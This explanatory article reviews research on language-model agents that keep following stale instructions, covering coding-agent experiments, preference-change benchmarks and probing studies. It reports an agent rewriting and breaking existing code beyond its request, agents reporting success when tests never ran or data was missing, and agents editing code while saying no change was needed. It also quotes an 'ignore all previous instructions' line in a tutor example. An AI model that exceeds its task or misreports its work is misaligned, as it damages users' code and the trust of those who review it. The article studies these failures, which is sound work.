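# Over-adherence to initial instructions in language-model agents, and how it affects adaptation to changing conditions

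## What does it mean for an agent to hold to its first instructions too long?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file reader or a calendar and using each result to choose its next action. It starts from instructions that people have written. These may be a system prompt that sets its role, rules and goals before any conversation begins, an instruction file in the project it works on, or the first request. Over-adherence to initial instructions occurs when the agent keeps following such an instruction after circumstances have changed in a way that would make its author want something else.

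Suppose a software team's Python program reports its progress with the print function, and the team's CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that the coding agent Claude Code loads at the start of every session, includes the line "Use print() for progress messages." Later the team moves the whole program to logging, Python's standard module for such messages, but nobody updates the file. When a developer asks for a new feature, the agent opens the existing modules, finds logging in all of them, and still uses print. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects around such conflicts, and the agents they tested followed the file in most of their choices.

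The agent followed a line in its instructions. Whether that was a mistake depends on the information it had and on what the team wanted by the time it acted.

### What an agent's context contains

A language model retains nothing of a task between calls. At each step, the harness (the software around the model) assembles a text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The context contains the instructions, the available tools and the record of the work so far, so an agent never starts from a blank slate, as Ye (2026) points out in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*.

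In the print case, the context builds up in roughly this order. The system prompt comes first. The maker of the agent writes it, though in a customer-service product the company running the service usually would. The harness also supplies definitions of the tools the agent may call. Next is CLAUDE.md, which the team writes, although Claude Code can draft one from the code. According to documentation from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, this file arrives as a user message after the system prompt. The developer's request follows. After that, the model adds its own messages and tool calls, and programs return tool output, which includes the text of the modules, test results and error messages. Claude Code can also load notes that the agent wrote for itself in earlier sessions.

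Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call these layers a "prompt stack" and observe that a model's output can reflect instructions from several parties, none of whom can fully see the others' constraints. A user may not know that a rule exists, and the rule's author may never learn that the user's circumstances have changed. Developers still want system-level instructions to persist across interactions, and train models accordingly. For example, a bank that tells its assistant never to disclose account numbers wants that rule to still apply in the fortieth message.

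That training teaches models to rank sources in an instruction hierarchy, with system and developer text above user text, and user text above tool output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. The ranking protects against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file to make the agent follow them.

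In the print case, the outdated line therefore reaches the model as an instruction, while the code that contradicts it arrives as tool output. But the hierarchy only determines whose commands the model should follow, not which facts are true, and a module that calls logging contains no command. OpenAI also says a model should set aside instructions it suspects are mistaken and those that a later message of equal rank contradicts or makes irrelevant. So the written policy lets an agent treat the code as evidence about whether the line in the file still applies.

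### A working definition

An agent over-adheres to an initial instruction when four conditions hold together:

1. The situation has changed since the author wrote the instruction.
2. The agent has evidence of the change.
3. The author, if informed, would want something else.
4. The agent could act differently, report the problem or ask.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) uses "stale" for a line that was once correct but that a later change to the code contradicted. This excludes instructions that were bad from the start. In its example from pyflow, an open-source project, the instruction file gives a command for running one set of tests. The command worked until July 2026, when the maintainers moved those tests to another folder. They edited the file twice after that without changing the line. The term describes the line, though, whether or not any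 agent acts on it.

It is harder to say what counts as evidence of a change, because someone may announce the change to the agent, or the agent may have to infer it from events and results. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with purpose-built test services. In the calendar service, the field for a meeting's participants changes from "attendees" to "guests" between tasks, and in one version of the test the tool definition in the agent's context lists the new name. An agent that still writes "attendees" in that version is acting against evidence it has. In the task-list service, the number for the highest priority changes from 1 to 4, but the tool definition stays the same, and in one condition the documentation gives only the permitted range. An agent that writes 1 in that condition has no evidence of the change before it acts, though it could read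 the stored task back afterwards and find the wrong priority.

An intermediate case is the agent that would have learned of the flip from a single search of fuller documentation but never searched. If unread documentation counted as evidence, the definition would require agents to check everything. It is cleaner to call this a failure to look and to reserve "over-adherence" for cases where the evidence is already in the context. The two often occur together, and a study that records only the final outcome cannot separate them.

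The condition about the author's wishes is counterfactual, and most of the disagreement is about this condition. Suppose the team with the print line had decided last week to switch from logging back to print, and had updated the instruction file first. The agent would see the same file and the same code, and using print would be right. The agent cannot tell from the code alone whether the file or the code is out of date, though the dates of recent changes might show which.

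Whether an agent holds to an instruction too long also depends on the kind of instruction. Xu and Wu contrast "Run the tests before you commit", a rule, with "We use print for progress messages", a description that anyone can check against the code. Even a hundred untested commits would not make the rule false. "Use print() for progress messages" is a problem because it is phrased as a rule but describes the code, so it still reads as an order after the code has changed.

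Some people who write instructions also want them to remain in force under exactly the pressure the agent meets. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor and tells it to give hints instead of solutions. A pupil then tells the tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The pupil's wishes have changed, or at least become clear, but the developer would still want hints, so the tutor should keep giving them.

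An agent rarely has no alternative. Even in an unattended run, where nobody can answer a question, it can describe the problem in its final reply. OpenAI's guidance is to ask before any potentially costly action if an instruction seems at odds with what the user intends. In Xu and Wu's experiments, Claude Code typically wrote `print` and then pointed out in its reply that the file and the code disagreed. This is still over-adherence, because the new code does not match the project, but it is milder than saying nothing, since the team learns which line to correct.

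Persistence as such, then, is neither a virtue nor a fault, as the combinations below show.

| | The agent persists | The agent departs |
|---|---|---|
| **The situation is unchanged** | Correct. The project still uses print, and the agent writes print. | Failure. The agent loses track of the line, overrides it, or obeys text that an outsider planted in a file. |
| **The situation has changed** | Over-adherence if the other three conditions hold. Correct if the author meant the instruction to outlast the change, as with the tutor. | Correct if the departure serves what the author would now want. Failure if the agent misjudges the author or exceeds its permissions. |

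If a test covers only changed situations, an agent that ignores its instructions can look flexible. The better experiments therefore include a control in which nothing changes. Ye runs such a control alongside every shift, and Xu and colleagues compare agents whose earlier experience is out of date with agents whose experience is still valid.

Users report agents disobeying instructions far more often than agents failing to adapt. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of the failures that people report when they delegate work to agents, classes 863 reports (13.0%) as violations of explicit instructions and only 35 (0.5%) as failures to adapt when circumstances changed during the work, a ratio of about 25 to 1. But the study counts only failures that people noticed. Users see at once that an agent has ignored an instruction, whereas an agent that follows an outdated one often finishes by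 reporting success. In the calendar case, the agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled when the stored event has no participants. The true ratio is probably lower, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Four behaviours that look alike

Several different things can lie behind an agent that carries on as before, and the word "rigid" covers all of them.

Obeying a stale instruction is the print case. A person with standing to give orders wrote the line, and the agent complies.

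An agent can repeat its own earlier actions without being told to. Nobody told the calendar agent to use the field "attendees". It had used that field once, the call had worked, and the record of the call was still in its context. The instruction hierarchy cannot directly explain this, because OpenAI's ranking gives the model's own earlier messages no authority, just as it gives none to tool output. Some of the copying looks like plain imitation, since Xu and colleagues found that agents also reproduced details that the task left open, such as the format of the start time.

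An agent may instead take a new action based on an outdated belief about the world. Xu and colleagues describe a test called ProEvolve, in which some agents received summaries of an earlier version of their environment. Its designers suspected that these agents relied on old information about which tools existed and did not check the current list. It is hard for an observer to tell whether an agent is acting on an outdated belief or repeating an earlier action. One calendar agent wrote in its reasoning, "I already know the format from the previous search", which describes a belief, but it then repeated an old call.

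Finally, an agent may pursue the right goal by a method that no longer works. The pyflow maintainers still want their tests run; only the folder has moved. An agent would be wrong to give up on testing, or to run the old command and treat the absence of failures as a pass. Ye isolates this behaviour by giving agents several groups of tools that do the same job and changing which group works without telling them, so that the task stays the same and only the method has to change.

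These categories overlap. The pyflow command, for example, is both a stale instruction and an outdated method, and the practical question is whether the agent should drop the instruction's purpose or only its wording. The categories also need different fixes. Correcting a line in CLAUDE.md doesn't help an agent that is copying its own last tool call. Most experiments measure one or two of the four categories, and the later sections specify which.

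### Human precedents

Psychologists have studied similar behaviour in people. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments on what he called the Einstellung effect, after a German word for attitude or setting. His subjects had to measure out an amount of water using three jars of fixed sizes. *Mind the Trap*, a later study, adapted his task. In one of its problems, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solver fills B, then pours off A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After a run of problems that can all be solved by B − A − 2C, the study presents jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18. The old formula still works, but A + C is much quicker. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6, the formula gives 9, while A − C gives the right answer.

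Luchins's practised subjects tended to use the long method where the short one would do. Ellis and Reingold (2014) report in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* that many declared a problem unsolvable when the long method failed, although people without the practice solved it quickly. Warning subjects "Don't be blind" helped somewhat, and over half then used the simplest solution on the remaining problems. Ellis and Reingold also describe a similar effect even in chess experts, who had found a familiar checkmate and reported searching for a shorter one while their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one.

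In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, the subject matches cards from a deck to one of four model cards and is told only whether each match is right or wrong. After a number of correct matches, the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning. Examiners separately count the errors that would have been correct under the previous rule. These are called perseverative errors, because perseveration means repeating an action after it has stopped working. According to *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience*, most patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex can learn the initial rule but often struggle to suppress it afterwards, even when the examiner keeps telling them they are wrong.

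Ye modelled the test of switching tool groups on this procedure, and cautions that a return to the old tools should be scored as perseveration only if the agent had settled on them before the change. Otherwise, the agent may still be exploring. Xu and colleagues also cite Luchins, and claim a resemblance in behaviour but not a shared mechanism.

Luchins's subjects learned their formula from their own successes, and the card sorters inferred a rule that nobody had stated, so neither precedent involves an outdated instruction. Both resemble the calendar agent that repeats its last call more closely than the coding agent that writes `print`, which has in its context a written instruction from someone entitled to give one.

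## What do coding agents do when a written instruction is out of date?

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. These were CLAUDE.md files, AGENTS.md files (an open format that several vendors' agents read) or both. In the average project, 52.6% of the statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Some lines worded as rules really describe the code, so a change in the code can make more of a typical file false than the share of descriptions suggests. Projects also give no reason for 74.0% of their directives, which makes it hard for an agent to judge whether the reason still holds.

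### How many instructions are stale?

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had committed 73.8% of the AI configuration artifacts in company repositories once and never modified them. These artifacts include agent definitions and reusable commands as well as instruction files. Xu and Wu cite the figure for 441 repositories, but only 217 of those had any validated artifacts, and the analysis of changes over time used 196. Among the popular public projects in Zarzycki's census, 81.8% had edited their instruction files since creating them.

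Neither number measures whether instructions are out of date, because a file can stay correct without edits or keep a wrong line despite them. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, Mehtiyev and colleagues found that the instruction file still gave the old location of a piece of code, even though maintainers had edited the file 13 times since the code moved.

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) measures outdated instructions more directly. Treude and Baltes ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories, looking for functions, files and other names that were in the code when the file was first committed but have since disappeared. The checker found at least one in 23.0% of the repositories. But it flagged only 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) as stale, and when one author inspected 50 of those,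 only 32 really were. The checker also misses names that developers added in later edits, and it cannot test conventions stated in plain words. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise prevalence. Most lines probably stay true, while a sizeable minority of projects probably have one or two that are out of date.

An instruction file that is out of date for even a short time can affect many sessions, because the agent loads it in each one. Xu and Wu report a case at the database company Supabase, which moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces. For 13 days after the move, one of the company's instruction documents told agents that the dashboard used React 18 and that they should skip React 19 patterns.

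### The file against the code

Xu and Wu gave each of their 40 Python projects three to eight modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for one new feature. Building the feature required four or five choices between a convention the existing code used throughout and a different one the instruction file specified. There were 16 kinds of choice, such as how to report messages and how to store money, and each kind appeared in both directions. For example, some instruction files specified print where the code used logging, and others did the reverse, so a model's general preference for logging could not produce the result.

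The two agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project twice with the instruction file alone and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The prompt contained only the feature request and did not mention conventions.

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Codex CLI followed the file more often (93.9%) than Claude Code did (86.4%).

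The exceptions were choices about money and choices about configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Xu and Wu do not explain why. For money, the reason may be that new code that stores it differently from the old code is likely to produce wrong amounts, not just look inconsistent, but the experiment did not test this.

The two agents otherwise differed mainly in what they did about the conflict. Claude Code mentioned it in 79 of its 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of the choices it made in those runs followed the file. A failure to notice the conflict therefore cannot explain its behaviour. One reply listed four existing modules that "still use logging" and other conventions that "go against CLAUDE.md". The agent had read the code and described the disagreement accurately, but it treated the code as wrong.

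Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed the file without comment. In the other 20 it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files, although the request was only for a new feature. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a named set of values called `Column` with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import `Column`. This is the most harmful result in the experiment, because the agent broke working code rather than just adding a few inconsistent lines.

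The additional one-sentence instruction was to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply. It had a large effect on both agents.

| | Claude Code, file only | Claude Code, with the sentence | Codex CLI, file only | Codex CLI, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choices that match the code** | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
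| **Runs that name the conflict** | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| **Runs that rewrite existing code** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **Runs that pass the tests** | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

With the sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% across both agents, and runs took slightly less time and slightly fewer tool calls. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the ranking of instructions above tool output. The result fits that account, since the sentence is itself an instruction that supports the code's conventions.

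The sentence, however, both ranks the code above the file and asks the agent to look for disagreements. For Claude Code, the ranking must account for most of the effect, because that agent was already reporting the conflict in nearly every run. For Codex CLI, the request may matter too, but no run tested the two parts separately. The file was also the outdated source in every project, so the experiment measures how much the sentence helps in that case, but not how much harm it does when the file is right and the code is outdated.

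### When the written standard is the worse guide

An agent that appears to follow a document might just be writing sensible code that the document happens to recommend. Xu and Wu dealt with this possibility by using both directions. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had run a sharper test two months earlier in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, with an experiment they added to a larger study after planning that study.

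The researchers wrote ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and built working code that contradicted either four or all ten of them. In the normal version, the document recommended good practice and the code did the opposite. For example, the document's rule was to store money as whole cents, while the code used decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. A script released each task only after the agent had finished the previous one, so the agent could not read the whole list and apply a single template.

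In all 39 trials, agents followed the document on every contested decision. The trials covered three models in one harness and a second harness of a different design. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 91% to 100%.

In an inverted arm of the 39 trials, the document required the worse practice and the existing code used the better one. Agents still followed the document. They divided money into fractions, recorded times without a time zone and read fields from incoming data without allowing for missing ones. Good coding sense would have led to the opposite choices, so it cannot explain the result. These agents followed the document on how to handle money, whereas Claude Code often did not in Xu and Wu's projects. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, and neither study can show which.

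Mohammadi and colleagues also measured how often an agent wrote the better form under three conditions, with ten trials of twelve tasks in each. The agent did so 100% of the time when the standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and 0% of the time when the standard demanded the worse form. They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place.

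The 33% also shows how much worse the agents did without a correct document, even though the code contained examples of the better convention. Agents in this experiment did not reliably learn a convention from examples.

### When agents follow the code instead

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite. The researchers ran 5,625 trials with four models, two in Claude Code and two in Codex CLI. In most trials, the agent had to add one endpoint (an address at which an application answers a particular request) to a small web application for managing tasks and projects. The researchers defined six pairs of implementations, such as returning a task's identifier as a number or as text, and the tests accepted either option in each pair.

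The researchers first deleted every existing endpoint to see what the agents would do without examples. All four models had the same default in each pair of options, and chose it in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then restored the endpoints, rewritten to use the other option in each pair. The agents followed the existing code, also in 359 of 360 trials.

How much the existing code influenced the agents depended heavily on where the examples were. When all three existing task endpoints used the non-standard form and the three project endpoints did not, 96% of new task endpoints adopted it. When only the project endpoints used it, 4% did. In one setting, moving two examples to different files, without changing the number of examples, raised adoption from 0 of 15 trials to 15 of 15.

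In the last stage, every existing endpoint used one form, but the researchers wanted agents to use the other. Agents did so in none of 60 trials without guidance, 38 of 60 with a code example in the task description, and 59 of 60 with a written rule. The example's effect varied widely between models. GPT-6 Sol followed it every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so for text identifiers. In a separate comparison, the rule worked in all 60 trials whether the researchers put it in the task description or in the instruction file. In four real open-source projects, a rule of this kind raised success from 0 of 120 trials to 117 of 120.

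These results are compatible with the other two experiments because the code conflicted with something different in each case. In the trials where agents gave up their defaults, no written line named the disputed choice. The task description also asked agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so those that copied it were complying with their instructions. When a written line did name a choice, agents mostly followed it.

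| Experiment | What the written text specified | What the existing code showed | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, existing endpoints rewritten | Follow existing conventions | The opposite of the agents' default | Followed the code in 359 of 360 trials |
| Zhu and colleagues, written rule | A particular form, with priority over the code | The other form | Followed the rule in 59 of 60 trials |
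| Mohammadi and colleagues | A particular practice | The opposite practice | Followed the document in 39 of 39 trials |
| Xu and Wu, file only | A particular convention | The other convention | Followed the file in 649 of 720 choices |
| Xu and Wu, with the sentence | A particular convention, but the code has priority | The other convention | Followed the code in 658 of 720 choices |

All five rows are consistent with agents putting a specific written instruction ahead of nearby code, and nearby code ahead of the model's default. Zhu and colleagues used a rule that included a statement of its priority over existing code, so their trials alone don't show that a rule without that statement is enough. But agents in the other two experiments also followed stale lines that had no such statement.

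With no written standard and only the existing code to guide them, agents produced the better form in only 33% of decisions in Mohammadi and colleagues' study, but in nearly all trials in Zhu and colleagues' study. The request to follow existing conventions may explain part of this difference. The location of the examples may explain more, since agents in the web application largely ignored examples from a different part of it.

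Whether the written rule is new, as in the web application, or out of date, as in Xu and Wu's projects, an agent sees much the same conflict between a line that specifies one form and code that uses another. Agents that readily follow written rules are easy to redirect, but for the same reason they also follow outdated rules that nobody has withdrawn.

### Stale lines from real projects

New code that breaks a convention often still runs, but an outdated path or command fails when the agent uses it. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three real instructions of the second kind, which maintainers had left in place after the code moved: pyflow's test command, the location of a file in cog, and a procedure for adding a component to aghub. Two Claude models in Claude Code fixed 22 small bugs with each line stale, corrected or deleted, in 732 runs overall.

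Agents used an outdated instruction more often when the task led them to it. They tried the old test location in 78 of 80 runs, since every fix ended with a test. They went to the folder named in the old procedure in 55 of 80 runs, mainly when the bug report was too vague to suggest another place to start. They never used the old file location, which none of the tasks required.

Most of these runs do not show over-adherence, because nothing in the agent's context showed that the path was wrong until the agent tried it. In 130 of the 133 runs that used a stale path, the agent then found the current one, after a median of two more calls, and agents fixed the bug in nearly every run. Over-adherence was clearer in aghub, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs even though the bug report named the module that now contained the function.

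The failure was also easy to miss. The old test command found no tests and ended with an error, but agents had used a second command to shorten its output, and the system reported only that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the fix ran no tests. In 76 of the 78 runs that used the old test location, the agent later got tests to run, so the failure did little harm in these small tasks. Measuring only whether the bug was fixed would not have revealed it.

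The agents mentioned the outdated path in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs. No agent suggested correcting the line or edited an instruction file, so the next session would have the same problem.

The deletion results qualify the advice from Mohammadi and colleagues. Deleting the procedure reduced the number of runs in which agents visited the old folder from 55 to 20. Some agents still went there because they guessed the old location from the structure of the code. Sonnet needed a median of 7.8 tool calls whether the test command was stale or deleted, compared with 5.8 when it was corrected. Correcting a line worked better than deleting it in both studies, so deletion is mainly useful when nobody knows what the correct line is.

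### Requests that no longer need any work

An initial request can go out of date just as a file can, for example when someone fixes a reported bug before an agent picks up the report. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks of this kind, in which the right response was to change nothing, and tested five models on them. The models tended to make changes anyway. Telling agents to reproduce the bug before writing a fix helped somewhat, but it also led them to leave partly fixed bugs unfinished.

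In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked agents ten times in a row to refactor code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. The user never said what to change or why. The agents worked on 60 Java programs that were already clean, of which 50 were short solutions to standard algorithm problems and 10 were highly graded student projects. Most of the measured improvement in quality came in the first turn, so there was little reason to continue after that.

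Agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped editing earliest, at about the third turn on average, while the three GPT models usually continued until about the tenth. Before its first stop, the model that edited least had already changed lines amounting to about 8 times the size of the original program, and GPT-5.4 had changed about 31 times. Models also resumed editing after their first stop. Claude Opus 4.8 changed the most after stopping, another 6.7 times the original size.

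Jiang and colleagues also report that agents edited code in the same turn in which they said that no change was needed. On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns that contained such a statement. A keyword detector identified the statements, and its reported precision of 0.72 is the share of flagged turns in which the agent made no edit. The 28% with edits therefore count both as detector errors and as contradictions by the agents, which makes the 71.7% figure weaker than it looks. Some of these turns may be replies that praised the code and then described a small improvement. The evidence that agents stopped and then resumed does not have this problem, since it depends only on changes to the files.

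Unlike a stale instruction file, the user in the refactoring case renewed the request at every turn. The agent therefore had fresh evidence that someone wanted more edits, and a developer who asks ten times may well expect ten changes. Jiang and colleagues chose this user as a worst case. Like Claude Code's behaviour in Xu and Wu's projects, the case shows that an agent can state the relevant fact in its reply and still act on the instruction.

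### How far the results carry

The strongest effects come from small projects that researchers built around a conflict. The instruction file in Xu and Wu's projects was wrong about every choice the agent had to make, whereas the median affected repository in Treude and Baltes's sample had one stale reference. A real project also has more signs of which source is newer, such as a change history or a discussion of the move to logging. An agent might use those signs, or it might miss them in a larger codebase.

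The runs were also unattended, so no developer could respond to Claude Code's notes about the conflict. A developer who read such a note could correct the file and ask for the new code again, and a wrong choice would then cause only a short delay. Codex CLI gave almost no such notes without the additional sentence, so a developer would have received its rewrites as a finished change to review. Nearly all the evidence comes from these two products, and they differed so much in this respect that the results for one are a poor guide to the other, or to other products.

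Finally, some teams update the file before they convert the code, so they want the agent to follow the file. If the conversion takes several months, an agent that copies the old modules adds more code to convert, and the one-sentence fix would make that copying more likely.

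## Do models revise when a person's needs change?

An agent whose instruction file conflicts with the code has to guess which is out of date, but a user can tell an assistant directly that their needs have changed. When a user who asked for gluten-free recipes says plainly a few weeks later that they want Mediterranean food instead, recent models can nearly always identify the current preference. Some become less reliable when the conversation keeps returning to the old preference. Models often fail when the user mentions only an event, such as a new job or a diagnosis, and the assistant has to infer what should change.

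Most tests of this kind concern something the user said earlier, not a system prompt or an instruction file. The instruction hierarchy ranks a user's early request no higher than their later messages, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the early request.

### When the person states the change

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a variable, such as a meal preference, changes one or more times and the model must report or use its current value. They call it stale binding when a model answers with an earlier value of the right variable. For example, if a user switches from gluten-free to Mediterranean food, answering "gluten-free" would be stale binding, but naming the user's favourite music would be a different mistake.

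In 24 procurement and scheduling scenarios, constraints changed and only one action was best under the final constraints. Four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, chose that action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The rest were invalid outputs, provider failures or truncated responses, so no valid answer followed an outdated constraint. In a harder test, 256 old values preceded the current one. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 prompts correctly, while the older GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of them.

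Models do less well when they learn of the change from a stored record, such as the notes many assistants write about a user and consult in later conversations. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system whose records have explicit fields for whether a preference still holds and in which situations. When a user retracted a preference, the record marked it as revoked. Yet of ten questions about retracted preferences, one agent using these records answered only one correctly and another answered two. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the records marked the changes about as clearly as a record can.

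*TellOnce* (2026) uses the term "access–compliance gap" for a similar problem, in which agents may repeat behaviour that a user has already corrected, even when they have access to the correction. The evidence comes mainly from simulated users. The gap resembles Claude Code's tendency to report a conflict with the instruction file and then follow the file anyway.

### Corrections in the middle of a task

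Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, argued that coding agents often fail to respond properly when users correct them. Brinsa, a consultant, had repeatedly told Claude Code where a bug seemed to be, but the agent continued with its existing plan. Brinsa's figures from real use come from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents.

That analysis looked for episodes of misalignment, in which an agent's work departed from what the developer wanted, and classified how each one ended. In 90.67% of episodes, the visible conversation did not show whether anyone had resolved the problem. Of the remaining 1,504, 91.49% were resolved only after the developer explicitly pushed back, 5.52% when the developer took over the work, and 2.99% when the agent corrected itself.

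These figures suggest that agents seldom catch their own mistakes, but they don't show that agents ignore corrections. The 91.49% are episodes in which the developer objected and the problem was then resolved, and there were about 17 of these for every episode in which the developer took over. If many corrections failed, they are probably among the nine-tenths of episodes with no visible ending. In those episodes, the developer may have objected repeatedly and then given up, or may have been satisfied and said nothing.

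One clear case of an agent failing to revise comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from 707 repositories. The agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter despite the user's corrections, without checking its assumptions before each edit. The session scored 10 out of 100 for success. It is presented as an example of a low score, so it doesn't show how common such sessions are. The user's goal seems to have stayed the same throughout, and the agent was holding on to its own belief about where the problem was, so this is not quite over-adherence to an instruction.

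Tests with simulated users measure how often agents fail, but not how often they fail by refusing to revise. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), requirements arrive over several turns of a coding session. With the benchmark's own simulated user, GPT-5.5 did best of five models and resolved 25.3% of tasks, while Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each resolved 14.7%. The failures include ordinary bugs, bad assumptions, and earlier requests that the agent never implemented. They also include cases where an agent broke working code to satisfy a new request, and so, if anything, adapted too readily.

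The complaints about coding agents may still be right despite the near-perfect scores on explicit changes. In a question-answering test, the model reads a settled fact and then only has to state it. An agent corrected during debugging already has a half-finished plan, several edited files and its own earlier explanation of the bug in its context. It has to work out how the correction affects all of these and still produce working code.

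The correction may also be wrong. A good agent would test a suggestion like "I think the problem is in the cache" before dropping its own diagnosis, but "Use the cache for this" is an instruction. Developers use both, sometimes in the same message, so a count of ignored corrections would need to separate them. None of these studies gave the same models the same correction both as a question and as an interruption, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a failure to revise and how much from the difficulty of the work.

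### When older statements surround the new one

Models can also miss an explicit change when the prompt contains older versions of the same fact. Guo and colleagues tested this by repeatedly assigning new values to one variable and adding unrelated lines to control the length of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when the value never changed, but its accuracy fell as old values accumulated, even though the prompts stayed the same length. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable.

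Larger models handled more revisions, but GPT-4o and models with around 70 billion parameters still made errors after 64 old values. They correctly answered every prompt of the same length that contained no revisions, so the errors were caused by the number of old values rather than the length of the text.

The wrong answers also tended to be recently outdated values. All seven of GPT-4o's errors in this test were one of the two most recently replaced values. This matters for claims that models cling to their *first* instructions because, at least in this task, the original value had no special influence, and the most common wrong answer was usually the value just before the current one.

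Qwen2.5-7B was much more likely to answer with an old value when the user repeated one near the question. In one set of dialogues, the user updated a preference and then mentioned the old value again shortly before the question. The model answered with an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of these dialogues, depending on the condition. The rate was 16.0% when the user instead updated a different preference just before the question.

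Guo and colleagues acknowledge that those dialogues were ambiguous, because a person who brings up gluten-free food again may have changed back. When they labelled the mention as a past choice that was no longer current, the rate of old answers fell to 25.5%. In a cleaner comparison, they kept the messages the same and changed only the position of the labelled mention. Moving it closer to the question raised the rate from 14.8% to 36.7%, though GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position. Proximity alone can therefore mislead a small model, but the highest rates also depend on wording that a person could misread.

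The small models still encoded the current value when they made these errors. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. On prompts where Qwen answered with an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. With randomly reassigned labels, the average was between 3.2% and 6.4% for the two models they probed.

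The problem was which values the model selected. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier position in the text. For each of the model's attention components, the researchers measured how much of the total attention to old and current values went to the old ones. This share was 19.4 percentage points higher on Qwen's failures than on its correct answers, after adjusting for length. The researchers also replaced the attention keys for the old values, which help determine how much attention those positions receive, with keys from a matched prompt that the model had answered correctly. The swap closed 49.2% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, which is good evidence that attention to old values contributes to the error.

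A simplified single-layer model shows why several old values cause more errors than one. Its chance of copying a value equals that value's share of the attention. If the current value and *k* old values all receive the same attention score, the current value's share is 1/(*k* + 1). With four old values, that share is one fifth, so the model will usually return an old value even though none of them scores higher than the current one.

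Current frontier models can still fail when changes depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 slots, then asked what a given slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, with nine of its responses cut off at the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state instead of the log. The task is more like bookkeeping than a user changing their mind, since one early mistake can carry through the rest of the log. An agent that can run code could also replay the log with a short program. Still, the results show a limit to the near-perfect scores above, which come from updates that each state the new value outright.

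### When only events suggest a change

People often don't announce that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes philosophical discussion in a Socratic style. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but never says so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that replies with more Socratic questions is following a stated preference that she no longer holds.

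Nobody can look up the true preference behind a real conversation, so the researchers had a program choose a simulated user's preferences and the life events that would change them. The program then generated six months of conversation, averaging about 4,300 turns, in which the user mentioned each event without stating the new preference. For each question, a model had to pick the best of five replies. If the preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually suited the old preference.

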